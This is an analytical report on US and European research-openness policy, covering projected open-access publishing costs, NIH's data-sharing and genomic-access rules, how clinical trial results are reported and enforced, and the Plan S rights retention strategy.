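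To project costs for 2026 to 2030, GAO varied prices and the number of papers. It used the price lists of six large publishers to estimate how fast charges might rise. Between 2019 and 2023, their average charge rose by 29.6 per cent in gold journals and 18.8 per cent in hybrid ones, or by 10.2 and 1.0 per cent after inflation. For the number of papers, GAO used the lowest and highest annual totals in its data. The estimated cost was $582 million to $937 million a year in 2024 dollars, and $3 billion to $4.5 billion over the five years. GAO's warning that annual costs may triple matches the top of the annual range.

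The range covers uncertainty about prices and output but not about how publishers and authors will behave. Three of GAO's assumptions push the estimate up. GAO assumed that every paper would carry a charge, including the kind that authors had made free only through a repository, which accounted for about 13 per cent of papers in 2024. It used list prices because it had no data on the discounts that many universities negotiate. It also assumed that the agencies would pay every charge, although libraries and other funders pay some.

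Even $937 million would be about half of one per cent of federal spending on research and development, but the burden on individual projects could be much heavier. One expert told GAO that researchers in poorly funded fields such as mathematics were unlikely to have several thousand dollars for each paper.

Of the nine agencies, only NIH had begun to analyse these costs, and GAO recommended that the other eight do so. Some officials seem not to have expected any costs, since a deposit itself is free.

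### Why the earlier estimates differ

OSTP had already produced three cost reports for Congress, with very different figures.

| OSTP report | Yearly estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $390 million to $789 million | Average cost to taxpayers of public access |
| November 2023 | $272 million to $378 million | Charges for federally funded papers, 2016 to 2021 |
| June 2024 | $135 million to $408 million | Charges for federally funded papers, 2016 to 2022 |

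The first figure measures something different from the other two. OSTP (2022) produced it for a report on the effects of removing the embargo, and GAO describes it as what public access would have cost through research budgets in 2021 and 2022. The later reports estimate what researchers were already paying while the embargo was still allowed.

OSTP's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Financing Mechanisms for Open Access Publishing* (2023) and its *Updated Report to the U.S. Congress on Financing Mechanisms for Open Access* (2024), published seven months later, differ mainly because the second added two databases to the comparison. The updated report also reused counts that Eric Schares had compiled for *Impact of the 2022 OSTP Memo* (2022). For papers published in 2016, the estimates ranged from $135 million to $281 million, depending on the database. The databases include different journals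 and sometimes differ on who funded a paper or whether it carried a charge. Even within a single database, OSTP's estimate for 2021 rose from $379 million to $408 million when it repeated the search about eight months later.

OSTP applied average charges from August 2023 to every year back to 2016, so its figures reflect growth in the number of papers that carried a charge but not the rise in prices. It used the highest charge each journal listed, ignored discounts, and said its totals were likely overestimates of what federal grants had paid. The totals came to between 0.09 and 0.25 per cent of the federal research budget.

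GAO criticized OSTP's 2024 report for focusing on the past. Congress had wanted to know how the new policy would affect research spending, but OSTP did not say whether it expected spending on charges to rise or fall, and it did not compare the policy with any alternative. The criticism is fair, though GAO's own forecast also considers only one way publishers might respond.

### The argument over GAO's forecast

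SPARC (2026) replied to GAO the day after the report came out. It accused the auditors of confusing public access with paying to publish and of treating publishers' current business model as permanent. SPARC pointed out that researchers do peer review for free, and that many scholarly societies and university presses already support public access without charging authors. It wanted the government to spend a fraction of the forecast $3 billion to $4.5 billion on alternatives, such as review services built around preprint servers.

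As SPARC says, the policy does not require anyone to pay, but a publisher can also charge for the repository route. In October 2023 the American Chemical Society, which publishes 17 of the 100 journals that carry the most federally funded research, began offering immediate deposit for a $2,500 "article development charge". The charge applies once the journal sends a manuscript out for peer review, and paying it doesn't guarantee acceptance.

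Some respected journals use alternatives to author charges. In the "subscribe to open" model, a journal makes a year's papers free to everyone if enough libraries subscribe, and authors pay nothing. Three of the top 100 journals met their targets for 2024. This shows that the model can work, but three journals are little evidence that it could replace charges across all federally funded research. Many of GAO's interviewees doubted that such models could operate at that scale. SPARC did not estimate what its proposal would cost.

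Publishers say they need either subscriptions or charges to survive. Their case is strongest for scholarly societies, which use journal income to pay for conferences and support for members. In one survey GAO cites, nearly half the societies said publishing supplied more than half their budget. One society told GAO it would have to more than double its charges if it lost its subscriptions.

The case is weaker for the large commercial firms. A 2020 study cited by GAO estimated that publishing an open-access article costs about $770 on average, roughly a quarter of the average charge in the top gold journals. Selective journals have higher costs because they also review the many papers they reject, but weak competition may explain some of the difference. The five largest publishers increased their share of articles from 39 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022.

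SPARC and GAO also disagree about quality. A large US publisher retracted more than 11,000 papers after it bought a company whose gold journals had published fraudulent work. SPARC calls this the predictable result of paying publishers for each article they accept. GAO agrees the incentive is a risk, but says it is unclear whether the spread of open-access journals has caused more fraud.

Publishers had complained about the process from the start. CHORUS's *Thoughts and Observations on the Policy Guidance of OSTP Memo* (2022), a personal opinion piece, claimed that OSTP wrote the memo without the publishing community's input. OSTP says it consulted large and small publishers, commercial and non-profit. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee also opposed the policy and tried to stop OSTP from carrying it out, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

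GAO's forecast is best read as the likely cost if agencies keep paying whatever journals charge. That assumption is plausible for the next few years because scientists' careers still depend on where they publish. It is less certain in the longer term because funders can refuse to pay, as NIH has proposed to do for charges above a set limit.

### The policy under a new administration

The Biden administration issued the second memo, and the Trump administration has kept it. In May 2025 the White House issued an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which set out nine principles for federal research, including transparency. In guidance that June, OSTP named open-access journals and public data repositories as ways to achieve transparency, and gave agencies 60 days to write plans for following the order. SPARC reports that agencies used these plans to show how their public access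 rules served the nine principles. The order thus gave the rules a second justification, which was probably more useful to agencies than the previous administration's language about equity. NIH also put its public access rules into effect several months earlier than planned.

The budget request for fiscal year 2027 supports free access less clearly. Besides restricting very high publishing costs, it would bar spending federal funds on "expensive subscriptions to academic journals", with the same exceptions. Under the 2022 memo, agencies should let grants cover reasonable publication costs. Agencies could follow both if they defined "reasonable" strictly, but GAO thought it was too soon to know how they would interpret the ban. A representative of the Association of American Publishers told Congress in April 2026 that researchers might have to pay publication fees themselves.

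By May 2026, four months after the deadline for policies to take effect, SPARC still listed nine agencies without an updated policy, including Defense, Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most had drafts awaiting approval, but a few had stopped work until the administration gave them further instructions. GAO made 11 recommendations, including that OSTP analyse the effects of the 2022 guidance and revise it if necessary. Agencies have until the end of 2026 to publish their policies on persistent identifiers, and up to a year after that to put them into effect.

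## NIH rules on sharing research data

The 2022 White House memo let agencies set their own timelines for sharing data not used in a publication. NIH had already set one in a 2020 policy that took effect in January 2023. Grantees are expected to share their data by the end of the award, even if they never publish. Each grantee writes their own plan for sharing data, so the policy's strength depends on what grantees promise and whether anyone checks that they do it.

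### From large grants to all research

NIH (2003) first asked for data-sharing plans in applications due from 1 October 2003, but only from teams requesting $500,000 or more in direct costs in any one year. Direct costs are the project's own costs, excluding the university's overheads. Applicants who couldn't share their data could explain why instead.

Under its 2003 policy, NIH expected "timely" release of research data. After several groups objected to sharing data before publication, it let teams wait until a journal accepted the main findings from the final dataset. NIH wanted scientists to have the first use of their data but not "prolonged exclusive use". If no journal accepted the findings, the deadline never came, so the policy had the same gap as a duty to make papers free to read.

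NIH (2020) replaced it with the Data Management and Sharing Policy, which closes the gap by adding a second deadline.

| | 2003 policy | Policy in force since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Applications for $500,000 or more in direct costs in any year | All research that NIH funds or conducts and that generates scientific data, whatever the size of the award |
| Data covered | Final research data | Data good enough to validate and replicate findings, published or not |
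| Deadline | Acceptance of the main findings for publication | Publication or the end of the award, whichever comes first |
| Who assesses the plan | NIH staff | NIH staff; peer reviewers may comment on the budget for sharing |
| Effect on the application's score | None | None |

NIH's definition of scientific data excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses, drafts, peer reviews and physical specimens. Some commenters wanted the definition to mention null and negative findings. NIH replied that the definition already covers them because it applies whether or not the data are published. It also acknowledged that important research may go unpublished because the results did not support the hypothesis.

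Suppose a team with a four-year grant runs two experiments. It publishes the first in year two and must share the data behind that paper on publication. The second experiment finds nothing, and the team doesn't publish it. A rule requiring free access to papers would not cover the second experiment's data, but NIH requires the team to share them by the end of the award. If NIH extends the grant by a year without more money, the deadline moves to the end of that year.

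Even when the team shares its data, it doesn't have to report what the second experiment found, so a reader would have to find the dataset, understand it and analyse it. The experiment also isn't listed in a public registry, as a clinical trial would be, so an outsider may never learn that the data exist.

### What a grantee has to promise

The policy requires researchers to submit a plan and to follow it once NIH has approved it. Some commenters wanted NIH to make sharing the default and allow only well-justified exceptions. NIH declined to impose a uniform duty to share because suitable sharing varies so much between fields and projects. Instead, it expects researchers to "maximize the appropriate sharing of scientific data" when they write their plans.

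NIH accepts ethical, legal and technical reasons for sharing less data, such as when participants agreed to only some uses of their data or records exist only on paper. These reasons can apply to research on people, animals or cells. NIH also recognises that American Indian and Alaska Native communities may want to manage their own data. Unlike the White House memo, the policy does not list business confidentiality or national competitiveness as grounds for withholding data, though a contract with a company could presumably count as a legal reason.

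Grantees can use their awards to pay for preparing and storing data. This includes storage that continues after the project, as long as they pay for it before the award ends.

The approved plan becomes a term of the award, so a grantee who breaks it faces the usual penalties, up to the loss of the award. These penalties are weaker for unpublished data because grantees don't have to share it until the funding ends, when NIH may have no further payment to withhold.

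### The shorter plan of 2026

Under the original guidance, a plan was a description of up to two pages. NIH (2026) replaced this with a form, which became compulsory for applications due from 25 May 2026. Most of it consists of yes-or-no questions:

- Will the team share as much as is appropriate of the data behind its papers and other findings?
- Will it share them by publication or, for other findings, by the end of the award?
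- Will the data stay available for at least as long as the repository or journal requires?
- If the data come from people, will the team protect their privacy and rights in the way NIH describes?

An applicant who plans to share less, later or for a shorter time has up to 300 words to give specific reasons. Applicants also list the expected types of data and a likely repository in no more than 100 words. The form's questions about findings cover preprints and conference papers, which mostly fall outside NIH's public access policy.

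NIH's *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026) presents the form as a simpler way to carry out an unchanged policy. NIH has kept the same deadline and definition of data, but it has since loosened its control over the plans. Grantees used to need its permission to change an approved plan. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026), from 1 October 2026 they only have to report the change in a progress report, even if they pick a different repository or a later date. NIH could still object, but it may not learn of the change until after the grantee has made it.

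Starting in fiscal year 2027, the update also extends the new form to existing awards, including those that began under the 2003 policy. NIH no longer requires plans for career development awards (K awards) because it considers these awards support for a scientist's career rather than for a research project. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, dates the exemption to 5 October 2026 and reports that it covers both active and new awards.

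NIH has also standardised the form across its institutes, some of which used to ask for more. Becker Medical Library's *Updated Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan Format* notes that the National Institute of Mental Health, for example, required a data validation schedule. The library adds that in June 2026 an NIH official said the agency was seriously considering collecting plans later, when it asks applicants likely to be funded for further documents. NIH had rejected that timing in 2020 because it wanted every applicant to think about sharing from the start.

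### Controlled access

Some data are useful to other scientists but too sensitive to put online. A person's genome, the complete set of their genes, may identify them even after researchers have removed their name. NIH's Genomic Data Sharing Policy (2014) sets rules for sharing large-scale genetic data. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) explains that participants' consent determines whether their data go into an open repository, which anyone can use, or a restricted one, which researchers have to apply to use.

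NIH slides on the policy's 2008 predecessor show the main steps, which are broadly as follows:

1. The team that collected the data removes names and other identifiers. It then submits the data to the repository, along with any limits on their use.
2. The repository lets anyone read the study's protocol and a description of the study.
3. A scientist who wants the genetic data files a request, which their institution co-signs. The scientist also accepts the terms of use and a code of conduct.
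4. A data access committee compares the proposed use with the limits on the data and decides whether to approve it.

NIH (2025) applies common security and access standards to repositories that it supports and where federal employees decide who gets access. The scientists who collected the data therefore don't make that decision, as they would if they kept the files and answered requests themselves. Descriptions of the data are public, so outsiders know what they can apply for. This lets a funder restrict access to sensitive data without letting the grantee keep them secret.

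Once a user has the data, however, NIH depends heavily on that user's honesty and competence. According to GAO, NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024 that some users had done research outside their approved project, unapproved people had gained access to data, and intruders had compromised servers. NIH learned of these violations from progress updates, whistleblowers and users who reported themselves. It did not proactively audit security measures such as encryption, so GAO warned that NIH could be missing other violations.

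Alder, a reporter for the news site FedScoop, reports that a federal inspector general found a similar problem in an NIH programme. The organisation running the programme's data systems had rated them as moderate risk, with NIH's involvement. NIH had not told the organisation that genomic data have national security implications and belong in the high-risk category.

### New limits on who can apply

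NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories, effective 4 April 2025. The ban follows a 2024 executive order meant to keep Americans' sensitive data from governments that might use them for purposes such as surveillance or coercion.

Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the agency was also ending projects already under way, according to an NIH spokesperson. The affected repositories hold data on subjects including cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development. Scientists in China had heavily used one of the cancer databases.

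A data access committee can weigh the purpose of each request, but the ban depends only on where the institution is, so a cancer researcher in Shanghai can't get the data however harmless the project. Even so, NIH could impose the ban only because it already controlled access. It could not have recalled data that people had downloaded from an open repository.

NIH also limits what approved users may do with the data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits them from sharing generative AI models trained on controlled-access human genomic data, including the models' parameters, the numbers learned in training. Users also may not enter such data into public AI tools. NIH is probably concerned that a model could memorise some of its training data and reveal it to people who have not been approved by a committee.

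In December, NIH (2025) proposed to extend controlled access well beyond genetics. Its draft policy lists 11 types of human data that institutions would have to protect, including personal health data, individual records from clinical trials and images of the head. Institutions could share these openly only in two situations:

- participants have explicitly agreed to open sharing, and the institution finds that the risk is very low;
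- a federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises open sharing.

Under the 2023 policy, researchers should consider whether human data need access controls, but they have more discretion than they would under the draft, which would make controls the default for the listed types. Requiring users only to register on a website would not qualify, because NIH wants someone to review each request before granting access.

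The proposal would also limit the Genomic Data Sharing Policy to human data from studies of at least 100 people. Teams would have to submit the data early enough for the repository to release it within six months after it was generated. NIH took comments until March 2026, and Harvard Medical School still listed the draft as under consideration that autumn.

### Whether the data follow

NIH has published a compliance rate for papers but doesn't seem to have published one for data. The closest evidence is in its announcement of the new form, where NIH reported that its institutes had evaluated more than 1,100 plans since 2023. Most were acceptable at once or after minor revisions, though many were too long and contained unnecessary detail. The review does not show how many grantees then shared their data.

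*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined 3,556 articles that BioMed Central published in January 2019. Nearly all of them had a data availability statement, most often saying that the data were available on reasonable request. The researchers then requested the data behind 1,792 articles whose statements indicated a willingness to share. Of the 1,792 authors asked, 254 (14 per cent) replied and 123 (6.8 per cent) provided the data.

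These authors published in international journals, and not all were NIH grantees. A statement in a journal is also weaker than a plan that a funder has approved, because an author who ignores a request risks little. Some authors may have been more willing to help a colleague with a specific scientific question than to help strangers conducting a survey. The result is therefore a poor estimate of compliance with NIH's policy. It is better evidence that promises to share "on request" are unreliable, and NIH prefers grantees to put data in an established repository rather than keep them and answer requests.

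Funders may check plans rather than data because plans are easier to judge. An official can read a short plan in a few minutes. NIH's standard is that data should be good enough to validate and replicate findings, and to test this, someone with the right expertise has to try to use them. A file may be in the repository but lack the labels or the description of methods that an outside researcher would need. NIH's conduct fits this explanation, since it has reviewed plans in bulk and adopted the new form partly to help it monitor compliance.

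But the difficulty of judging quality can't explain why most authors sent Gabelica and colleagues no data at all. The researchers discovered this just by emailing them. A funder could check just as easily whether a dataset is in a repository, especially if it has a persistent identifier, as some commenters pointed out to NIH. Grantees already have to describe their data sharing in progress reports. NIH could require an identifier there for each dataset, much as it requires a reference number for each paper. This would expose grantees who had shared nothing, though it would not show whether the shared data were useful.

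It is harder to know which datasets should exist. If a paper is public, an official can see that its data are missing. For unpublished work, the plan is the main record of what a team expected to collect, and the 2026 form makes plans less detailed. The list of data types can't exceed 100 words, and NIH accepts that applicants can't foresee every type. Grantees can also now change their plans without permission. An official looking for the missing data from a failed experiment might have very little information to work with.

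## Reporting the results of NIH-funded clinical trials

NIH knows more about its clinical trials than about most of the other experiments it funds, because each team must enter its trial in a public register at about the time the first participant joins. The team must later post its results there, whether or not it writes a paper. NIH has required teams to post results since January 2017, but for the first five years it did little when they failed to do so.

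### Trials that never reached a journal

NIH wanted to counter selective publication, in which published findings differ systematically from unpublished ones. Suppose ten teams test a drug and only the three that see a benefit publish. A doctor who reads every published paper will conclude that the drug works.

In *Publication of NIH funded trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, Ross, Tse and colleagues (2012) measured how many trials went unpublished. They took the 635 NIH-funded trials registered since September 2005 whose teams had recorded a completion date up to the end of 2008. Two researchers independently searched Medline, the main index of biomedical journals, for a paper on each trial. A third searched again in June 2011 for any they had not found. Only 46 per cent of the trials had led to a paper within 30 months of completion. By the last search, a median of 51 months after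 completion, 203 trials (32 per cent) still had none. These trials had enrolled, or planned to enrol, about 60,000 people.

The search could have missed results in conference abstracts or on a university's website. But the researchers also left out trials with no recorded completion date, which earlier work had found were less likely to lead to a paper. They think 32 per cent is a conservative estimate, partly for this reason.

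The study measured how many trials went unpublished, but not whether their results were worse than those of published trials. Some teams may not have published because they ran out of time or money, or lost interest. As evidence of bias, Ross and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which peer reviewers were more likely to recommend papers with positive findings.

### What NIH requires

When NIH proposed a reporting policy in 2014, some commenters said its public access policy already made it unnecessary. In its reply, NIH (2016) cited the 32 per cent figure and a later study of 51 US academic medical centres, which had not published 43 per cent of their trials two years after completion.

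The 2007 statute on trial reporting left out phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people, and treatments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate, such as surgery and behavioural therapy. NIH's policy covers these too if NIH pays for any part of the trial. It works as follows:

1. The applicant submits a plan for registering the trial and reporting its results, which can be a brief statement. The plan becomes a term of the award.
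2. The team registers the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov no later than 21 days after the first participant enrols.
3. Within a year of the primary completion date, the team submits summary results. These include how many people started and finished, what happened on each outcome the team had said it would measure, any adverse events (medical problems during the trial), and the plan for the statistical analysis.
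4. Staff at the National Library of Medicine check the entry for apparent errors and post it.

The deadline also applies to trials that stop early. A team can wait up to two more years if the product still needs FDA approval. It can also ask for an extension for good cause, or for a waiver on grounds such as privacy or national security.

Several academics objected to the one-year limit because they also have to teach, treat patients and apply for grants, usually without the central support staff that companies have. Others feared that results from small or early trials would mislead the public. NIH kept the limit and the broad scope, arguing that people who take risks in a trial of any size are owed a contribution to knowledge. It let grantees charge the cost of administrative help to their awards.

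Another worry was that journals would reject papers whose results were already online. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had largely removed that risk by announcing that it would not treat a register entry as prior publication. An entry lists every planned outcome without interpretation or peer review, while a paper usually discusses selected outcomes and explains what they mean.

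NIH has since narrowed the policy by changing its definition of a clinical trial. For applications due from 25 May 2026, NIH no longer counts basic experimental studies involving humans as clinical trials, according to AAMC's *Clinical Trials*, a guide from the association of US medical schools. These studies intervene on people mainly to learn how the body or mind works. The rest of the policy still stands. NIH cited it as binding in *Request for Information* (2026), an August notice that proposes sharing summary results with participants.

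### A list of what researchers started

To calculate what share of trials went unreported, an analyst needs the total number of trials, including those nobody wrote up. A register can provide that total if teams list their trials in it before they know the results. Otherwise, teams with disappointing results could leave their trials out.

In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors gave researchers a reason to register trials early by making registration a condition of publication in its member journals. Registrations rose sharply. A trial's record stays in the registry even if the team later loses interest.

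Early registration also exposes a subtler kind of selection, in which a team chooses its main outcome after looking at the data. If the team had already registered weight loss as its main outcome but its paper emphasises a fall in blood pressure, readers can see the switch, which late registration could have hidden.

ClinicalTrials.gov does not list every NIH-funded trial. Relias Media's *Failure to Report Study Findings in Timely Manner Erodes Public Trust* describes a study of 413 NIH-funded trials in children, of which 85.7 per cent were on the register and only 64.1 per cent had registered in advance. An analyst who started from the register would have missed about 59 of these trials.

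A funder can find such gaps by checking the registry against its own list of awards. NIH now collects details of each trial from grantees, including the registration number, and its systems compare them with ClinicalTrials.gov. This gives NIH a more reliable way to spot missing results than the short data management plans it accepts for other research.

### The inspector general's audit

NIH is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Office of Inspector General audits it independently. *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported…* (2022) examined all 72 trials that the office identified as having results due in 2019 or 2020. NIH's own scientists ran half of them, and outside grantees such as universities and hospitals ran the other half.

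| Results | NIH's own scientists | Outside grantees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Late | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Not submitted | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| All trials | 36 | 36 | 72 |

None of the 37 teams that submitted results late or not at all had an extension or waiver. NIH posted results an average of 14 days after receiving them, so the delays came from the researchers.

When the auditors checked again in February 2022, 14 of the 25 teams with missing results had submitted them, and one had withdrawn a trial that never recruited anyone. This brought the total to 61 of 71 trials with results, or 86 per cent, compared with 49 per cent on time. Late reporting was a bigger problem than non-reporting, though ten trials still had no results more than a year after they were due.

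NIH treated its own scientists and outside grantees differently. Its in-house office began sending reminders about six months before the deadline, and it sent notices of noncompliance to 15 of the 16 scientists who missed it. Outside grantees got no advance reminders. The central office responsible for them sent a notice to only one of the 21 that broke the rule, and that grantee then reported its results 299 days late.

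This comparison suggests that reminders and notices lead researchers to report results they would otherwise leave unreported, but do less to make them report on time. NIH's own scientists were only slightly more likely than outside researchers to report on time, but far more likely to have reported by the time of the audit. They are also NIH employees, which may explain part of the difference.

Some researchers told NIH that the submission system was hard to use, that it required a different format from their trial proposals, and that adding data to some fields could overwrite what was already there. NIH had not acted on these complaints.

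NIH also kept funding teams that had not reported their results. Of the 37 teams that broke the rule, 21 started another NIH-funded trial before submitting the overdue results. For trials under the 2007 statute, NIH is supposed to verify that results have been submitted before it releases the rest of a grant or a future grant to the same grantee. An NIH official told the auditors that the agency did not restrict funding because doing so would halt money to the entire institution, and that it preferred to work with university staff.

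### NIH's response and the newest figures

NIH accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations: to improve its procedures, take enforcement action and help researchers with the system. It had already adopted a policy for its own scientists in January 2022, with penalties ranging from a refusal to approve future trials to dismissal. NIH told the auditors that in the policy's first few months, all of its scientists with results due had reported them, and that those who received a notice did so within 30 days.

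NIH adopted much the same check for outside grantees that it uses for missing papers, so their next year's funding now also depends on registering the trial and reporting its results. NIH also began redesigning ClinicalTrials.gov. The HHS Office of Inspector General recorded all three recommendations as implemented on 15 March 2023.

*NIH Toughens Enforcement of Delayed Clinical Trials Reporting*, a 2023 *Science* article reprinted by Harvard Catalyst, reports that GAO found NIH had brought 235 outside researchers into compliance with the registration and reporting rules between July and November 2022. NIH also told two of its own scientists that it would not approve any more of their research until they reported overdue results, and both then reported them.

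In March 2023, Lauer, then the head of NIH's outside research programme, published what seem to be the agency's newest detailed figures. They cover 530 trials by outside grantees with results due from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 96 per cent had reported their results, but only 37 per cent had met the deadline. A funder that counted only whether trials eventually reported could call this near-perfect compliance, but it would overlook delays that may matter to doctors waiting for the results.

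According to Informa Connect's *NIH mulls "enforcement actions" for firms that miss trial result publication timelines*, the share of results reported on time rose from 28.6 per cent of those due in 2020 to 45 per cent of those due in 2022. The average time taken to report fell from 740 days to 400. The *Science* article describes the 400 days as a delay past the deadline, but it seems more likely to be the total time since the trial's completion, because nearly half the teams had reported by day 365.

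These figures aren't directly comparable with the audit's. The auditors counted 36 outside trials due to report results over two years, whereas NIH's percentages imply about 56 in 2020 alone, so the auditors and NIH must have used different lists. Even with a public register, analysts have to decide which trials were required to report.

Registration itself did not improve. GAO found that in each year from 2019 to 2022, teams registered 16 to 18 per cent of trials late. Deborah Zarin, a former director of ClinicalTrials.gov and one of Ross's co-authors, compared this to running 18 per cent of trials without participants' informed consent.

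### Whether pressure raised reporting

The NIH policy almost certainly made more results public than journals alone would have. About 68 per cent of the trials that Ross and colleagues studied had led to a paper, and only 4 per cent had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, though many had no duty to post any. If publication rates stayed similar, a reporting rate of 96 per cent means that roughly a quarter of all trials now have public results that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The estimate is rough because publication was already getting faster before the policy began.

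Enforcement's share of the gain is harder to determine. Reporting improved as NIH began to pursue individual researchers, and some complied soon after a specific warning. But 14 of the results the audit had found missing arrived by February 2022, months before the main campaign against late grantees. The pandemic may also have delayed results due in 2020 and made later years look better by comparison.

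According to TranspariMED, a campaign group, GAO's 2023 audit found that compliance had significantly improved, although NIH had not yet suspended any funding and had only one grants compliance officer monitoring registration and reporting. The threat of a penalty may have been enough to improve compliance once researchers knew that someone was checking.

The FDA's experience with the 2007 statute is similar. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes notices the agency sent to two drug companies, Acceleron in 2021 and Ocugen in 2022. Both submitted their results, even though the FDA had never collected a fine for missing trial data. Acceleron had published its results behind a paywall in 2019. Two companies are weak evidence of how thousands of others would respond, and the agency may have chosen cases it expected to win.

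Outsiders have tried publicity instead. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford started a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. The site names trials whose results are overdue under the statute, ranks their sponsors and estimates the fines the government could have imposed.

Reporting under the statute has improved since the early years. In 2012 The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reporting of NIH Sponsored Trials* described a study in which nearly four out of five trials missed the requirement. A later *Lancet* study, summarised by Clinical Trials Arena, found that 41 per cent of trials reported results within a year and 36 per cent did not report any. Trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to report on time. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6 per cent of the trials most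 likely to be covered by the statute had no reported results. The three counts use different sets of trials, so the trend is only approximate.

TranspariMED notes that compliance with the statute rose despite the lack of effective FDA enforcement, so publicity may have helped. But the government also clarified the statute's requirements in a 2016 regulation, and NIH tightened its own rules, so these figures don't show what the website contributed. The website could not have existed without the register, and NIH and the FDA also need the register's records to know whom to contact.

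Many results are still missing despite public lists and warnings. On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded, and asked them to comply voluntarily. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, thinks NIH could solve 95 per cent of its own problem by cutting off funding to one institution with a bad record. His figure is a guess, but the trial's own grant may have run out by the time the results are due, as with late papers, and NIH could then withhold only the institution's other funding.

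## Plan S and its measured effect

Unlike NIH, most European funders are too small to change how medical journals behave. In September 2018, twelve of them announced a joint open-access policy called Plan S. They formed a group, cOAlition S, to carry it out, and hoped that together they could change journals' business models as well as their own grantees' habits.

The coalition now has 28 members, including the European Commission, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, Britain's largest public research funder), and charities such as Wellcome and the Gates Foundation. *Plan S* (Karatzia, 2026), the coalition's annual review for 2025, describes an informal alliance whose members remain responsible for their own policies. The coalition's central office had the equivalent of two full-time staff that year and cost about €545,000. Plan S binds researchers only when a member writes it into its grants,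 much as the White House memo depends on US agencies to carry it out.

### What the funders agreed

Plan S has ten principles. cOAlition S's *Rationale for the Revisions Made to the Plan S Principles and Implementation* (2019) lists the fundamental principles that members kept when they revised the plan after a public consultation. These include no paywalls, no embargoes and, by default, a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone reuse a paper if they credit its authors. Plan S was stricter than NIH, which at the time still allowed a 12-month delay and gave readers no general right to reuse papers.

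The funders also promised that authors would not have to pay publication charges themselves, and that research would be judged on its merits, whichever journal it appears in. The second promise matters because a scientist whose next grant depends on a paper in a famous journal has good reason to resist any rule that makes it harder to publish there.

Plan S requires grantees to make their peer-reviewed publications free to access. cOAlition S strongly encourages them to share data and post preprints, but the plan requires neither, and it does not require them to report their results.

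The first members of cOAlition S put Plan S into effect in 2021. A few months earlier, the coalition had explained in slides what funders would pay for under each of the three routes available to authors (cOAlition S, 2020).

| Route | What the author does | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Open-access journal or platform | Publishes where every paper is free to read | The funder supports any publication charge |
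| Transformative arrangement | Publishes in a subscription journal that has a deal to move towards open access | Usually the university or a group of universities; funders could contribute |
| Repository | Publishes in a subscription journal and deposits the accepted manuscript at once, under an open licence | Nobody needs to pay; funders do not cover hybrid charges |

The coalition built a website, the Journal Checker Tool, where authors enter a journal, a funder and a university to find out which routes are open to them. The result depends on all three. For example, a publisher's deal may cover one university but not another. Users have run more than 1.5 million searches since January 2021.

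Transformative arrangements were a response to hybrid journals, which could collect a subscription from a library and a publication charge from an author at the same university. Under a transformative agreement, also called a "read and publish" agreement, the university pays the publisher a single sum for both. Universities often negotiate these agreements through a national consortium. As more papers in a journal become free to read, the publisher is supposed to drop subscriptions. A transformative journal is meant to make the same change, but authors still pay a charge for each paper. cOAlition S (2019) allowed members to help pay for these arrangements only for a limited period.

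### Keeping the right to share a manuscript

The repository route needs a way round publishers that insist on an embargo. The coalition's answer was its rights retention strategy, which works as follows:

1. The funder requires the author to make the accepted manuscript free immediately under an open licence, normally CC BY.
2. When submitting the paper, the author includes a standard statement from the funder. It tells the journal that this licence will apply to the accepted manuscript.
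3. The journal reviews the paper. If it accepts, the author may sign a publishing agreement.
4. The author deposits the manuscript, and anyone can read it as soon as the journal publishes the paper.

Because the author commits to the licence before signing anything with the journal, a later agreement should not be able to remove the right to share. NIH relies on similar reasoning, but its licence comes from federal grant regulations and exists from the start of the award. Under Plan S, authors have to remember to include the statement, and they may have to argue with a journal that objects.

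Some universities now handle rights retention for their researchers. The University of Edinburgh's policy, in force from January 2022, applies it to all the university's research papers, whoever funded them. Under such policies, researchers give the university a non-exclusive licence to share their work. *Galvanising the Open Access Community* (De Castro, Herb and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of Plan S, counted more than 30 UK universities with such policies.

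Britain was unusually well prepared for rights retention. Its copyright law is permissive, and its universities already collected accepted manuscripts because the national assessment of university research required them to. In countries with stricter copyright law, rights retention can be difficult or impossible. Some of these countries are considering a "secondary publishing right", which would legally allow authors to share their work whatever they had signed with a publisher.

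Few papers seem to depend on rights retention so far. cOAlition S's annual review for 2024, *Plan S* (2025), attributes only 239 of UKRI's 20,575 fully compliant papers to the repository route, along with 104 of 3,910 at the Dutch Research Council and 69 of 2,856 at the Gates Foundation. These counts leave out some deposits, since a manuscript may also be in a repository when the journal's version is free. Rights retention may also help universities that rarely use it. De Castro and colleagues argue that a consortium can bargain harder with a publisher when readers can get the manuscripts elsewhere, though they don't measure the savings.

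### Who complied, and who checked

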